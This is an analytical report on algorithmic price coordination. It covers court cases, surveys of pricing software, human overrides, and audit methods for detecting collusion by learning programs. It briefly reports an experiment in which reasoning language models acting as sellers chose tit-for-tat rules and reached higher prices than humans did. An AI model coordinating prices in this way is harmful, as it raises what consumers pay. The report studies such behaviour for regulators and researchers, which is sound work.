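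Trod later also pleaded guilty in the US to fixing poster prices on Amazon over the same months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Online Retailer Pleads Guilty for Fixing Prices of Wall Posters*. The British and American authorities coordinated their searches. The two best-known cases of price fixing by algorithm therefore come from the same small trade and share a defendant. They prove that people can use repricers to carry out an agreement, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

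### Hotels that bought the same program

In the poster cases, the sellers had plainly agreed. Guests at casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had a much harder time showing an agreement when they sued several hotels and Cendyn, whose program GuestRev recommends room prices at least once a day. Hotels could let GuestRev upload prices automatically, and the guests alleged that Cendyn advertised an acceptance rate of 90 percent.

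The guests first alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub, the competing hotels as the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels as the rim. The trial court found too little in the complaint to infer such an agreement. The hotels had adopted the software over about a decade, starting with Caesars in late 2004, which is hard to reconcile with a joint decision.

On appeal in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the guests dropped this claim and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, which ruled in August 2025, therefore assumed that the hotels had no agreement and asked only whether the licences themselves restrained competition. It concluded that they did not, because each hotel could still set its own prices and had as much reason to compete as before. The judges compared the software to a market research firm that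 several hotels might hire. A hotel could also lawfully choose the program knowing that its competitors used it.

The judges said their analysis might change if the software shared one hotel's confidential data with others. They did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control over its prices.

The court's reasoning about incentives can be challenged on economic grounds. When rivals match price cuts quickly, a firm may have no reason to cut its price, even without any agreement. Shared software that misjudges demand, as Calder-Wang and Kim suggest may happen with rents, could also raise prices while each firm still tries to beat the others. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny despite experts' agreement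 that it can facilitate collusion. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported.

Three months later, another appeals court reached the opposite result about software from the same vendor. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), guests at Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that Cendyn's program combined the hotels' current, non-public prices and occupancy to recommend rates to each hotel. They also alleged that the hotels had stopped offering cheap rooms to attract gamblers. The judges held that these claims, if true, could support a finding of conspiracy, and sent the case back to the lower court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes this as the first time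 a federal appeals court had let algorithmic price-fixing claims survive a motion to dismiss.

A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important factor in such cases. It also mattered that the Atlantic City guests had kept their claim of an agreement among the hotels. But judges must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at this stage, and neither court examined how the software worked or whether it raised room rates.

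Lower courts have also divided over shared software. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes two rulings from the same federal court in Illinois. In June 2025 the court let a claim proceed over MultiPlan, which recommends how much health insurers should pay doctors outside their networks. The judge inferred an agreement because an insurer that used MultiPlan when its competitors did not would risk losing subscribers. In December the court dismissed a claim over Datacomp, which gave mobile home companies detailed data on competitors' rents. The complaint did not allege that Datacomp made recommendations.

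Arguments from self-interest don't always establish an agreement. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, points out that a firm can gain by giving a skilled vendor its confidential data even if no competitor does the same, so sharing data is weak evidence of an agreement. Emails are also harder to interpret than in the poster cases. A manufacturer that discusses retail prices with competing shops looks suspicious, but a pricing vendor's clients pay it to discuss prices.

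### Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Amazon, filed in September 2023, partly concerns a pricing program called Project Nessie. The FTC says that Nessie predicted which price increases other online shops would follow, raised Amazon's prices on those products, and kept them high if the other shops followed. The FTC alleges neither an agreement nor a shared vendor. It alleges that Amazon switched the program on and off between 2015 and 2019 and that the program cost shoppers more than $1 billion.

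The two sellers from the earlier example show why this could pay. Suppose both charge 15 and earn 250 a month. One raises its price to 18, and the other's software, which is set to match, immediately follows. Both now earn 400 a month. If the rival doesn't follow, the first seller gives up after a day, having lost about 8 in profit. Even if a successful increase lasts only a month, the attempt is worthwhile as long as the rival follows at least one time in 19. With better predictions, the seller would avoid many of the failures.

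If the allegations are right, Amazon exploited its rivals' automatic responses, much as the sellers who reset their prices on its marketplace exploited undercutting rules. Even if Nessie learned its predictions from data, this would not be a case of independent learning algorithms reaching a high price together, because people at Amazon had decided to look for price increases that others would follow.

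Amazon replied that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised the tool. It said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving some prices to unsustainably low levels, ran on only some products, and did not work as intended, so the company scrapped it. By both accounts, the program kept prices above the level that automatic matching would have produced. The two sides disagree about whether that level was an ordinary competitive price or an unintended result of the matching rules. Amazon's cost and sales records could help settle this. A federal judge allowed the FTC's case to proceed in 2024 and later set the trial for February 2027.

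### Petrol-pricing software in Canada and Brazil

The German petrol study could not establish which stations had bought which program, but Canada's competition authority may be able to do so for its own market. In July 2024, the Competition Bureau (2024) announced a court order requiring Kalibrate, a vendor that also had German clients, to hand over records. The Bureau is investigating how Kalibrate advises petrol stations on pricing and lets them see what their competitors are doing. Kalibrate also owns a large historical database on the Canadian fuel market.

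In late 2025 the Competition Bureau still listed the inquiry as ongoing, with no conclusion of wrongdoing. Harrington wrote in January 2026 that Brazil's competition agency was also investigating petrol pricing, and that there were no cases in petrol markets yet. Kalibrate's records could show when each client started using its software and whether competing stations received advice based on each other's data. If the Bureau published those dates, researchers could repeat the German analysis without inferring adoption from prices.

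### The cases by source of coordination

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of coordination that authorities or plaintiffs allege, including those over rental software.

| Source of coordination | Case | Outcome or latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed, software carried it out | Topkins and Trod, US | Guilty pleas |
| | Trod and GB eye, UK | Infringement decision; Trod admitted it |
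| Shared pricing software | RealPage, US Justice Department | Settled without a finding |
| | RealPage and Yardi, Canada | Closed; too few landlords used the software |
| | *Gibson*, Las Vegas hotels | Dismissed |
| | *Cornish-Adebiyi*, Atlantic City hotels | Revived in July 2026 |
| | MultiPlan, health insurers | Survived a motion to dismiss |
| | Datacomp, mobile homes | Dismissed |
| | Kalibrate, Canada | Under investigation |
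| | Petrol-pricing software, Brazil | Under investigation |
| Fixed rules reacting to one another | Project Nessie, US | Trial set for February 2027 |
| Independent learners | None | – |

Two of the eleven cases concern agreements between people, eight concern shared software or data, and one concerns automatic responses. Only the two poster cases ended with an admission or a finding of coordination. The classification of the petrol inquiries is provisional because neither authority has announced its findings. Shared software would make up an even larger share of a complete list, since Bloomberg Law counts dozens of such lawsuits.

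No competition authority or court appears to have found that independent learners coordinated prices.

### Why the empty row is weak evidence

The main reason is legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law behind most of these cases, requires some form of agreement. The Third Circuit lists the phrases courts use for this, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Besides similar prices, plaintiffs need what lawyers call plus factors, which are clues to a hidden agreement, such as evidence that a firm had a motive to conspire or acted against its own interests. If two programs had learned separately to stay at 20, there would be no agreement to find, and the high prices would generally be lawful. An authority would have little reason to open a case, and it could lose one even after proving exactly what had happened.

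The law also influences what plaintiffs allege. Customers who suspect that software has raised the prices they pay have to allege an agreement or a harmful contract, whatever they believe the cause to be. They would therefore blame people and vendors even in a market where algorithms that learned independently were responsible.

Pricing programs that learned to coordinate on their own would also not come to light the way the British poster agreement did. GB eye knew what it had agreed to and could confess in return for immunity, but the owner of a learning program might notice only that profits had improved. There would be no emails about ignore lists, and no employee would need to write to a competitor when the software failed.

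Authorities do not pursue every question, even when they have a case. The CMA considered whether GB eye's software provider had helped with the agreement, but decided this was not a priority. It also looked into whether Trod had similar arrangements with other sellers, but narrowed its investigation to GB eye.

Newer laws also focus on shared software. Since January 2026, California has banned certain uses of a "common pricing algorithm", which the law, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, defines as one that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data. A program that a single firm develops and runs only for itself seems to fall outside that definition. The FTC can reach more conduct because it can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, and its claim about Nessie relies on that power. Harrington is working on a separate remedy for harm that a vendor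 causes without its clients' request, approval or knowledge.

The existing cases provide a little evidence about whether pricing programs learn to coordinate by themselves. Investigators have searched offices and obtained internal records from several companies that use pricing software, and they might have come across programs that had done so. But they mostly looked at competitors who had spoken to each other or bought from the same vendor, and the files cover almost no markets where each firm runs its own learning program. Authorities that can study a market without first suspecting an offence, such as the CMA, would be better placed to examine those markets.

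## How many deployed systems learn, and how often people overrule them

To estimate how often independent learning programs coordinate, we would first need to know how many markets have at least two rivals using such programs and people who mostly leave the programs' prices unchanged. Broader counts don't help much. For example, price cycles were rare in Musolff's Amazon data, but that rate is for programs that follow fixed rules, not ones that learn.

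### What the surveys counted

Between June 2015 and March 2016, the European Commission collected answers from 1,051 retailers about online trade. According to its *Final report on the E-commerce Sector Inquiry* (2017), a majority tracked competitors' online prices, and two thirds of those used software that adjusted their own prices in response. The law firm Osborne Clarke puts the share that tracked competitors at about half, so roughly a third of the retailers had such software. That figure includes rule-based repricers and doesn't show how much of the software could learn.

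A much newer official figure has the same limitation. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports on a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 UK firms, which ended in January 2026. In the survey, 21 percent of firms used "market-responsive pricing", and 31 percent expected to within a year. The Bank defines this as using algorithms, including AI, to adjust prices in response to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices. Its separate category for rules-based pricing covers things like peak train fares and automatic changes when stock levels change. A repricer set to "one cent below the cheapest rival" would therefore seem to count as market-responsive, alongside software that learns.

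Lombardelli and Patel also write that algorithmic collusion is "still rare". Their survey can't support this, since it asked which pricing methods firms used, not what happened to prices. Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy (2026), in *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, reviewed the research for the same institution and found it inconclusive on whether algorithmic pricing raises prices.

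General surveys of AI use are even less useful here. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study in which around 70 percent of firms in 12 euro area countries reported some use of AI in 2025, but only 7 percent called their use significant. The 70 percent presumably includes firms that only use a chatbot to draft emails.

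### What repricing vendors claim to sell

Sellers can buy repricing software that is advertised as self-learning. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) used data from October 2021 to examine 185 repricing products, from 130 companies, that could change prices automatically. The vendors described 101 of these products (55 percent) as using AI, but only 50 (27 percent) as self-learning.

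Calzolari and Hanspach could not inspect the software, so these are marketing claims. Most vendors that advertised AI gave few details of how they trained it or on what data. Those that gave details mentioned either the client's past sales or A/B tests, which compare the results of different prices. A program trained this way learns how customers respond to a price, which differs from learning how a rival responds. But it could still charge high prices, as sellers in Wu and Zeevi's model can when they stop experimenting too soon.

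Fees are an indirect check on the advertising claims, but the results are mixed. For a hypothetical shop with 15,000 products, software advertised as AI or self-learning cost an average of €1,968 a month, compared with €339 for the rest. Yet among the 34 most expensive products, 32 percent were advertised as self-learning, barely more than in the whole sample, and only 44 percent as using AI, less than in the whole sample. More than half of the products had no published fee, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

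The 27 percent is also a share of products, and nobody knows how many sellers use each product. Amazon gives its sellers a free repricer with simple fixed rules, which could easily have more users than many self-learning products combined. Hillenbrand and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues, write that rule-based tools remain "vastly more prevalent" in e-commerce than complex AI tools.

The overview leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which may include the most advanced programs. *Science of price experimentation at Amazon* describes one such internal service, which tests pricing changes, in some designs by switching them on and off for each product. Amazon learns from these tests, but part of the learning happens when its staff read the results.

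Machine learning can also be used to imitate a person's pricing rather than to learn which prices are profitable. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices. Profits rose when the salespeople saw recommendations from their own models.

Even a program that learned by trial and error may have stopped learning by the time it sets real prices. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) say in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* that firms often train such programs in simulation and then use the finished strategy. Outsiders could hardly distinguish a program with a fixed strategy from one following a rule that somebody wrote. The paper also cites evidence that some companies use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, to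 set prices.

### Language models as sellers

Language models could spread faster than earlier learning programs, because a seller needs no pricing expertise to ask one for a price. Hillenbrand and colleagues report that some repricing tools already offer advice from a language model. In an extension of their experiment, they replaced the human participants with language models, which wrote rules on the same dashboard.

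Models that reason before answering reached substantially higher prices than the human participants had. They often chose tit-for-tat rules, which match a rival's price. Models without this ability chose undercutting rules more often, and their prices were low. If a shop used a language model to choose its pricing rule, a simple repricer would then apply it, and anyone watching the prices would see only a fixed rule.

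It is unclear how many sellers or advertisers let a language model set live prices or bids directly. The Bank of England's market-responsive category would include such models, but it has no separate count of them. In April 2026, Savagar and colleagues still listed the effect of agentic AI (AI that acts on a user's behalf) as a subject needing more research.

### Hotel managers who rarely change their prices

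Many pricing programs only make recommendations, and a person decides whether to follow them. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) studies nine European hotels, mostly family-run, that bought recommendations from the same company. The data cover about 14 months and include almost 6 million daily records, each showing the actual and recommended price of a room for a particular arrival date.

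The program changed its recommendation for a room about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they set the exact price recommended 84 percent of the time. That figure comes from cases where the previous price had also matched the recommendation, which over-represents managers who tend to follow the program. Across all the data, the share was 66.5 percent.

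The managers overruled the program mostly by leaving prices unchanged. Accepting a recommendation took a single click, while entering a different price meant opening another screen, and pricing was a small part of the manager's job. Even when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent, managers in the 84 percent sample changed the price on only about one day in seven. A researcher who looked only at price changes would conclude that the program largely determined prices, even though most of its recommendations had no effect.

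Garcia and colleagues also think the program exaggerates price changes to get the managers' attention. When managers entered their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72 percent for every 1 percent change in the recommendation, as if they expected some exaggeration. The researchers' model implies that the program overstates the changes it calculates to be right by about 20 percent. If it calculated that a €100 room should cost €110, it would recommend €112. The researchers had no access to the program, so they inferred this from the managers' behaviour.

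In the same model, the managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent compared with never changing a price. Handing all decisions to the program would have reduced those losses by 4 to 36 percent, mainly because prices would have changed more often. Hotels therefore have a reason to give up control. Doing so would make coordination easier, because a rival may well profit from cutting its price when a manager takes a month to react, as with the slow seller in the earlier example.

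The study can't show whether the recommendations led to coordination between hotels, because the researchers deliberately chose hotels that were not next to another client of the same company.

### Blocking the managers at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion shop, a program sets prices unless somebody intervenes. It forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts, then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Safety limits prevent sudden changes, for example by capping how far a price can move in a week. Category managers can override the program's prices, but only to lower them, and they apply the same discount in every country. Their changes accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

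Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested the effect of the managers' changes by blocking some of them at random. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. Their first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and included only the half of the changes that a forecast had ranked as worst. The managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking their changes raised prices by 30 percent, cut revenue by 60 percent and raised profit by 237 percent. The profit percentage exaggerates the gain, because the baseline profit was probably close to zero. With the managers' discounts in place, half of these products lost money and the other half made a profit.

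The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked every change the managers proposed for a randomly chosen group of them. Among products where managers had intervened, blocking the changes raised prices by about 14 percent and cut revenue by 38 percent, but had no statistically significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the changes that the forecast had ranked in the better half did reduce profit, so a company that can tell good changes from bad ones has a reason to keep its managers involved.

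Zalando's managers lowered prices below what the program would have charged, so human control worked against high prices here. But they could not raise prices, and managers with more freedom might do so. A low override rate also doesn't imply the kind of program that worries economists, one that can answer a rival's price cut within minutes. People left about 93 percent of the Zalando program's daily prices alone, but it plans weekly discounts under safety limits and is badly suited to responding that fast.

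Human control can also undo coordination when the program has learned to collude. Normann and colleagues gave 200 laboratory participants the option of using a Q-learning program that the researchers had already trained, while another 100 set prices without it. Customers would pay up to 4, and the program charged 4 as long as its rival did. It answered a price cut by charging 1, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1. Two copies of the program would have kept charging the monopoly price of 4.

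Between 45 and 86 percent of participants chose to use the pricing program, depending on the round and how much control they kept. More used it when they could override its prices, but use fell as they gained experience. By the last of five rounds, prices were lower in the groups that had access to the program than in the group without it. Some participants had overridden the program's high prices, and others had declined to use it and undercut a rival who did. The experiment was small and simple, but it suggests that simulations in which every seller permanently hands over control will overstate the danger.

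### From adopters to markets

Assad and colleagues inferred that about 20 percent of petrol stations in Germany had adopted pricing software. At that rate, if every station decided independently, both stations would have adopted it in about 4 percent of two-station markets (0.2 × 0.2), and all three in about 0.8 percent of three-station markets.

In reality, brand-wide decisions can make the share of fully automated markets smaller or larger, depending on where the brand's competitors are:

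| How the 20 percent are spread | Two-station markets where both have adopted |
|---|---|
| One brand adopts everywhere, and its neighbours all belong to other brands | 0% |
| Two of ten equally large brands adopt everywhere, and each market has two different brands chosen at random | 2.2% |
| Every station decides independently | 4% |
| 40 percent of stations adopt in half the country, and none in the other half | 8% |
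| Adopters are always next to other adopters | 20% |

The share of station pairs in which both stations adopt is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the adoption rate and ρ is the correlation between the two stations' adoption decisions. At 20 percent adoption, this share is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

The 2021 draft of the German study has enough numbers to check whether two stations in the same postcode adopted independently. Of nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, about 390 had one adopter and about 100, or roughly 8 percent, had two. That makes about 590 adopters among 2,600 stations, or 23 percent. If stations had decided independently, only about 67 postcodes would have had two adopters. The surplus of 33 is close to the 30 or so postcodes where both stations qualified as adopters in the same month, which are the most likely to include false matches.

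The number of postcodes with two learning programs must be smaller still. If one adopter in three was a false match, and errors at neighbouring stations were unrelated, about 44 of the 100 postcodes would have two real adopters. If a quarter of real adopters had software that learned, both stations would have it in about three postcodes. Both fractions are guesses. The quarter is close to the share of online repricers advertised as self-learning, but petrol software may be quite different from what online sellers buy. If the true number is close to three, learning programs could coordinate in every postcode where both stations use them and hardly affect the national average.

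The number of such markets could also grow much faster than adoption. If the share of firms with market-responsive pricing rises from 21 to 31 percent, as UK firms expect, and each firm decides independently whether to adopt it, the share of two-firm markets where both have it would rise from 4.4 to 9.6 percent. The share of three-firm markets where all have it would more than triple, from 0.9 to 3 percent.

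## How coordination is detected, and how the tests can mislead

If independent learners face each other in only a few markets, as rough figures for German petrol stations suggest, researchers need a way to identify those markets. Researchers and authorities have relied on five main methods. None is enough on its own, because each can rule out some innocent explanations for high prices but not others.

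| Method | What it observes | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices or margins before and after adoption | Prices, wholesale costs, adoption dates | Cost shocks that also affect non-adopters | Better demand forecasts, pooled information, differences in speed |
| Markets with one seller and with several | The same, plus who competes with whom | Forecasts that would help a lone seller equally; simple speed differences, if margins rise only where every firm has adopted | Pooled information, matching rules, local cost shocks |
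| Responses to a rival's price cut | Time and size of each price change | Sellers that ignore each other; common cost shocks, if the cut was random | Matching rules, ordinary competitive responses |
| Conduct test | Prices, sales, product features | Differences in cost and demand that the model captures | Contact between managers, pooled information, errors in the demand model |
| Inspection of rules or code | Settings, inputs, goals | Pooled data or an instruction to match, if the program has neither | Whether prices rose, and often what a learning program will do |

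### Higher margins without coordination

Better demand forecasts can raise margins even at a petrol station with no competitor. Suppose the station pays 10 a unit and sells 30 − p units on quiet days and 50 − p on busy ones, where p is its price. If it can't predict which kind of day is coming, its best single price is 25. Over one quiet and one busy day, it sells 30 units and earns 15 on each.

With software that predicts the kind of day, the station charges 20 on the quiet day and 30 on the busy one. It still sells 30 units and its average posted price is still 25, but two thirds of its sales are now at the higher price. Its average margin therefore rises 11 percent, to 16.67 a unit. A researcher with sales data could mistake the increase for weaker competition, while one with only posted prices would see no change in the average.

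For this reason, Assad, Calvano and colleagues, whose teams ran the German petrol study and the best-known simulations, recommend comparing stations with and without competitors (review, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, 2021). The comparison assumes that forecasts are about equally useful to both groups. If demand is harder to predict where drivers can easily go elsewhere, forecasts alone could raise margins more at stations with competitors.

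Pooled information is harder to rule out because its effect, like that of coordination, should grow as more neighbouring firms use the same program. To tell them apart, researchers need a second outcome that should differ between the two, such as occupancy in the rental study.

### Harrington's test for coordinated adoption

Competitors that buy the same vendor's pricing program may have agreed to do so or decided separately. Harrington proposes a way to tell which, based on how the vendor would design the program in each case (*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, 2024).

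If the firms agreed, the vendor sets prices to maximise the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. As more firms join, fewer outsiders are left to undercut them, so the adopters' average price rises.

If the firms decided separately whether to adopt the program, the vendor can charge each one at most the difference between its profit with and without it. If the vendor raises the average price the program sets above the competitive level, an adopter earns more because the other adopters charge more. But a firm without the program also benefits from its rivals' higher prices and can undercut them, so its profit rises even more, which makes the program worth less to a buyer. The vendor therefore does best to leave the average price at the competitive level and make the program respond strongly to demand, which firms can't do by themselves.

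In Harrington's model, a firm sells a − b × (its own price) + d × (its rivals' average price). The strength of demand, a, varies around an average of µ, and each unit costs c. The competitive price is (µ + bc)/(2b − d). With the values Harrington uses for the paper's charts (b = 1, d = 0.75, c = 10 and µ = 100), that is 88, and the formulas give these average prices:

| Share of firms that adopt | Adopters, separate decisions | Adopters, by agreement | Non-adopters, if the others agreed |
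|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| 50% | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| 75% | 88 | 142 | 105 |

An authority would run the test by regressing adopters' prices on the adoption rate, across markets or over time. It would need to know who adopted, what they charged and what else affected their prices. Harrington prefers this test to comparing adopters with non-adopters, since adopters might have lower costs.

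The data must cover a representative mix of strong and weak demand. Even when firms decide separately, the program's price responds more strongly to demand as more firms adopt it. If adoption rises from 25 to 75 percent in the example, the price when a = 120 rises from 100 to 111, while the price when a = 80 falls from 76 to 65. A sample taken only in busy periods would therefore suggest an agreement where there was none. An auditor with access to the program could avoid this error by running it on the full range of demand and checking whether higher adoption raises the price at almost every level of demand or only when demand is strong.

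The test also assumes that the vendor knows about any agreement, adjusts the program as adoption changes, and sells to many firms, none of which influences the others' decisions. Adoption must be unrelated to costs as well. If high-cost firms adopt first, the average price of adopters may fall as others join, which could hide an agreement. The average may rise if low-cost firms adopt first, which could suggest an agreement where none exists.

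Harrington calls the German petrol study a proof of concept, but the study fits the test only loosely because the stations' vendors are unknown. Harrington also notes that the test does not apply to markets with only two firms, because an agreement between them requires both to adopt, which leaves no partial adoption to compare. Some of the most striking German results come from two-firm markets.

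A positive result is also weaker evidence of an agreement than the model implies, because independent algorithms that had learned to collude could also charge more as their number grew. A shared program that misjudges demand in the way Calder-Wang and Kim suggest could produce the same pattern. Harrington accepts that other models may not support the test. A defendant in hotel-pricing litigation hired Harrington after the study began, though according to the paper nobody funded the work.

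### Punishment or poor learning?

Programs that punish price cuts can produce the same price records as programs that never learned to undercut. But a newcomer or a better program could profitably undercut the ones that never learned, so competition should remove high prices more easily when they result from poor learning.

Programs can fail to discover a better price because they experiment at the same time. If the two sellers at 20 both try 19 in the same month, each program earns 450 instead of 500 and rates 19 as the worse price. Neither records the 900 it would have earned by charging 19 alone. Bichler and colleagues cite simulations by Hansen and co-authors in which programs sometimes explored prices in this correlated way and ended up charging more than the competitive price. The two prices would fall and recover together, which a researcher could easily mistake for a price cut followed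 by punishment.

An effective threat of punishment may leave no trace in prices, because it deters the price cuts that would trigger the punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that a price record shows only one path through a program's strategy. It does not show what the program would have done after a price cut that never happened.

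Real sellers seldom cut prices at random. If wholesale costs fall, one seller may cut its price and the other may follow a few minutes later because its own costs have fallen too. Technical faults, such as the skipped resets on Amazon that Musolff used, are more useful because they are closer to random. A fault that briefly lowered one learning program's price would be close to the forced price cut in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues.

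Researchers with access to both programs can also check whether each program's strategy is nearly the most profitable reply to the other's. Calvano and colleagues did this and found that it usually was. A program that had failed to learn would do badly on this check. Assad, Calvano and colleagues note that authorities can't examine a manager's mind this way, but could in principle run such experiments on a pricing program.

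### Questioning a copy of the program

Reading the code or settings works well for detecting coordination by fixed rules. In the British poster case, "rule 55" explicitly set GB eye's program to match Trod's prices. A learned strategy is much harder to read. Each Q-learning program in the simulations holds 15 profit estimates for each of the 225 possible pairs of last-round prices, or 3,375 numbers in total, none of them labeled as a punishment.

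Running the program can reveal more, but the result may depend on the test conditions. Assad, Calvano and colleagues warn that commercial programs have no standard format and may behave differently against different rivals. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change prices at different times, as they usually do in practice, collusion depends strongly on what information the programs use. A test that omits some of that information could therefore give the wrong answer.

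Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose that an auditor test a frozen copy of each program to find what it would charge after every possible combination of prices, then map which combination leads to which. Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price, which makes nine combinations. If the programs compete, all nine may lead straight to both charging the low price. If they collude, both charging the high price leads to both charging it again, while most other combinations lead back to the high price only through a bottleneck on the map, where both charge the low price as punishment.

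In 1,800 simulated pairs of Q-learning programs, the size of the largest bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with how far profits exceeded the competitive level. The auditor can draw the map without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

A bottleneck does not prove collusion, because it may also come from an operational limit or from arbitrary responses to situations the program rarely met in training. The method also misses programs that punish a price cut forever, because their map never leads back to the high price. In the researchers' smallest model, 27 of the 28 strategy pairs that looked competitive punished price cuts forever, although the learning programs rarely produced such pairs.

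The number of questions also grows quickly. Three sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of two rounds have about 11.4 million combinations of past prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn have tested the method only on simulated programs. An auditor of a real program would have to verify that the frozen copy was the version in use.

### Auditing a program's records for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses only the data a pricing program collects. It tests for regret, which is the extra profit a seller would have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. For example, if a seller and its rival both charge 20, and the seller earns 500 a month but would have earned 900 at 19, its regret is at least 400. If both sellers charge 11 and can set only whole-number prices, neither could have earned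 more by charging a different price, so their regret is zero.

The audit doesn't require proof of why a seller passed up the extra profit. Programs that keep prices high through punishment would fail it, and so would programs that never learned to undercut.

Regret usually means how much less a seller earned than it would have by charging the best single price throughout, chosen in hindsight. This measure can miss collusion. Suppose buyers will pay up to 18 in January, 14 in February, and 12 in March and April. Two sellers know this and always charge the maximum. Each earns 400, 200, 100 and 100, or 800 in total. If one seller had instead charged a cent less than 18, 14 or 12 in all four months, it would have earned just under 800 in each case, so its regret is zero. But if it had undercut its rival by a cent every month, it would have earned almost 1,600.

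Hartline and his co-authors therefore use calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged. Leaving out an adjustment for prices chosen at random, the formula is:

R = the largest possible average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p]

Here p is the price charged in each round, and σ is a rule such as "replace 18 with 17.99 and 14 with 13.99". A seller passes if its regret shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.

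To calculate regret, the auditor must estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. The original proposal required the pricing program to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For untried prices, its audit assumes the highest regret that the data allow, so the seller has to show that it is competing. A competitive seller that rarely tries different prices may still fail the audit.

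The auditor also needs a good estimate of the seller's costs. Two sellers that charge 20 and have a true cost of 10 would pass the audit if the auditor accepted 19 as a plausible cost, because undercutting to 19 would then earn nothing. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, collusive Q-learning sellers failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the accepted range extended far above the true cost.

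A seller that sets prices badly can also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since a firm that wants to make money can easily get a better program. Differences in speed are more awkward. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slow shop has a regret of about $141 a week, which is how much more it could have earned by cutting its price if the fast shop's price had stayed the same. The slow shop would fail the audit even if an employee set its prices by hand every Sunday, while the fast shop would pass.

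The method also needs a lot of data, which makes it better suited to busy online markets than to, say, apartments.

### What authorities have tried

No authority appears to have used a regret-based audit on a live pricing system. In one of the few official investigations of live pricing algorithms, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case in December 2022 against Ryanair, Wizz Air, EasyJet and ITA over suspected coordination through algorithms on flights to and from Sicily. The AGCM found no evidence of collusion, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Dear flights, the Antitrust acquits the companies*.

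A broader investigation followed in November 2023 and ended with AGCM's *Pricing Algorithms in Passenger Air Transport on Domestic Routes* (2025). According to L'Unione Sarda's *The Antitrust Authority's report on the high cost of flights*, the authority again found no evidence of collusion, either in how the algorithms worked or in how fares moved. That is useful evidence against collusion on these routes. However, L'Unione Sarda's *Flights to Sardinia, the Antitrust confirms heavy increases in summer* reported that a consumer group took the preliminary report to mean that the authority could not tell how much the algorithms contributed to high fares.

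In Britain, the CMA says it is "actively screening for algorithmic collusion" and has built the expertise to investigate algorithmic systems. It can use a market investigation to deal with coordination without proving an agreement. The UK government's consultation *Refining our competition regime* proposes stronger powers to investigate algorithms. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that the CMA could require firms to generate information about their algorithms and run A/B tests. If those tests could include prices, the CMA might be able to order a price cut in a real market as a test.

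The European Commission is also reviewing pricing algorithms. In March 2026 its acting competition chief, Linsey McCallum, said staff had found some "red flags" (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*). A red flag is weaker evidence of coordination if the same screen would also flag many competitive markets.

### Why most alarms can be false

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. An authority screens 1,000 markets, and firms really coordinate in 20 of them. The screen catches 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other markets:

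| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No coordination | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged markets have real coordination, so the authority would be wrong about three times out of four if it treated each flag as a finding. The screen is still useful, because a flagged market is about 12 times as likely to have coordination as a market picked at random.

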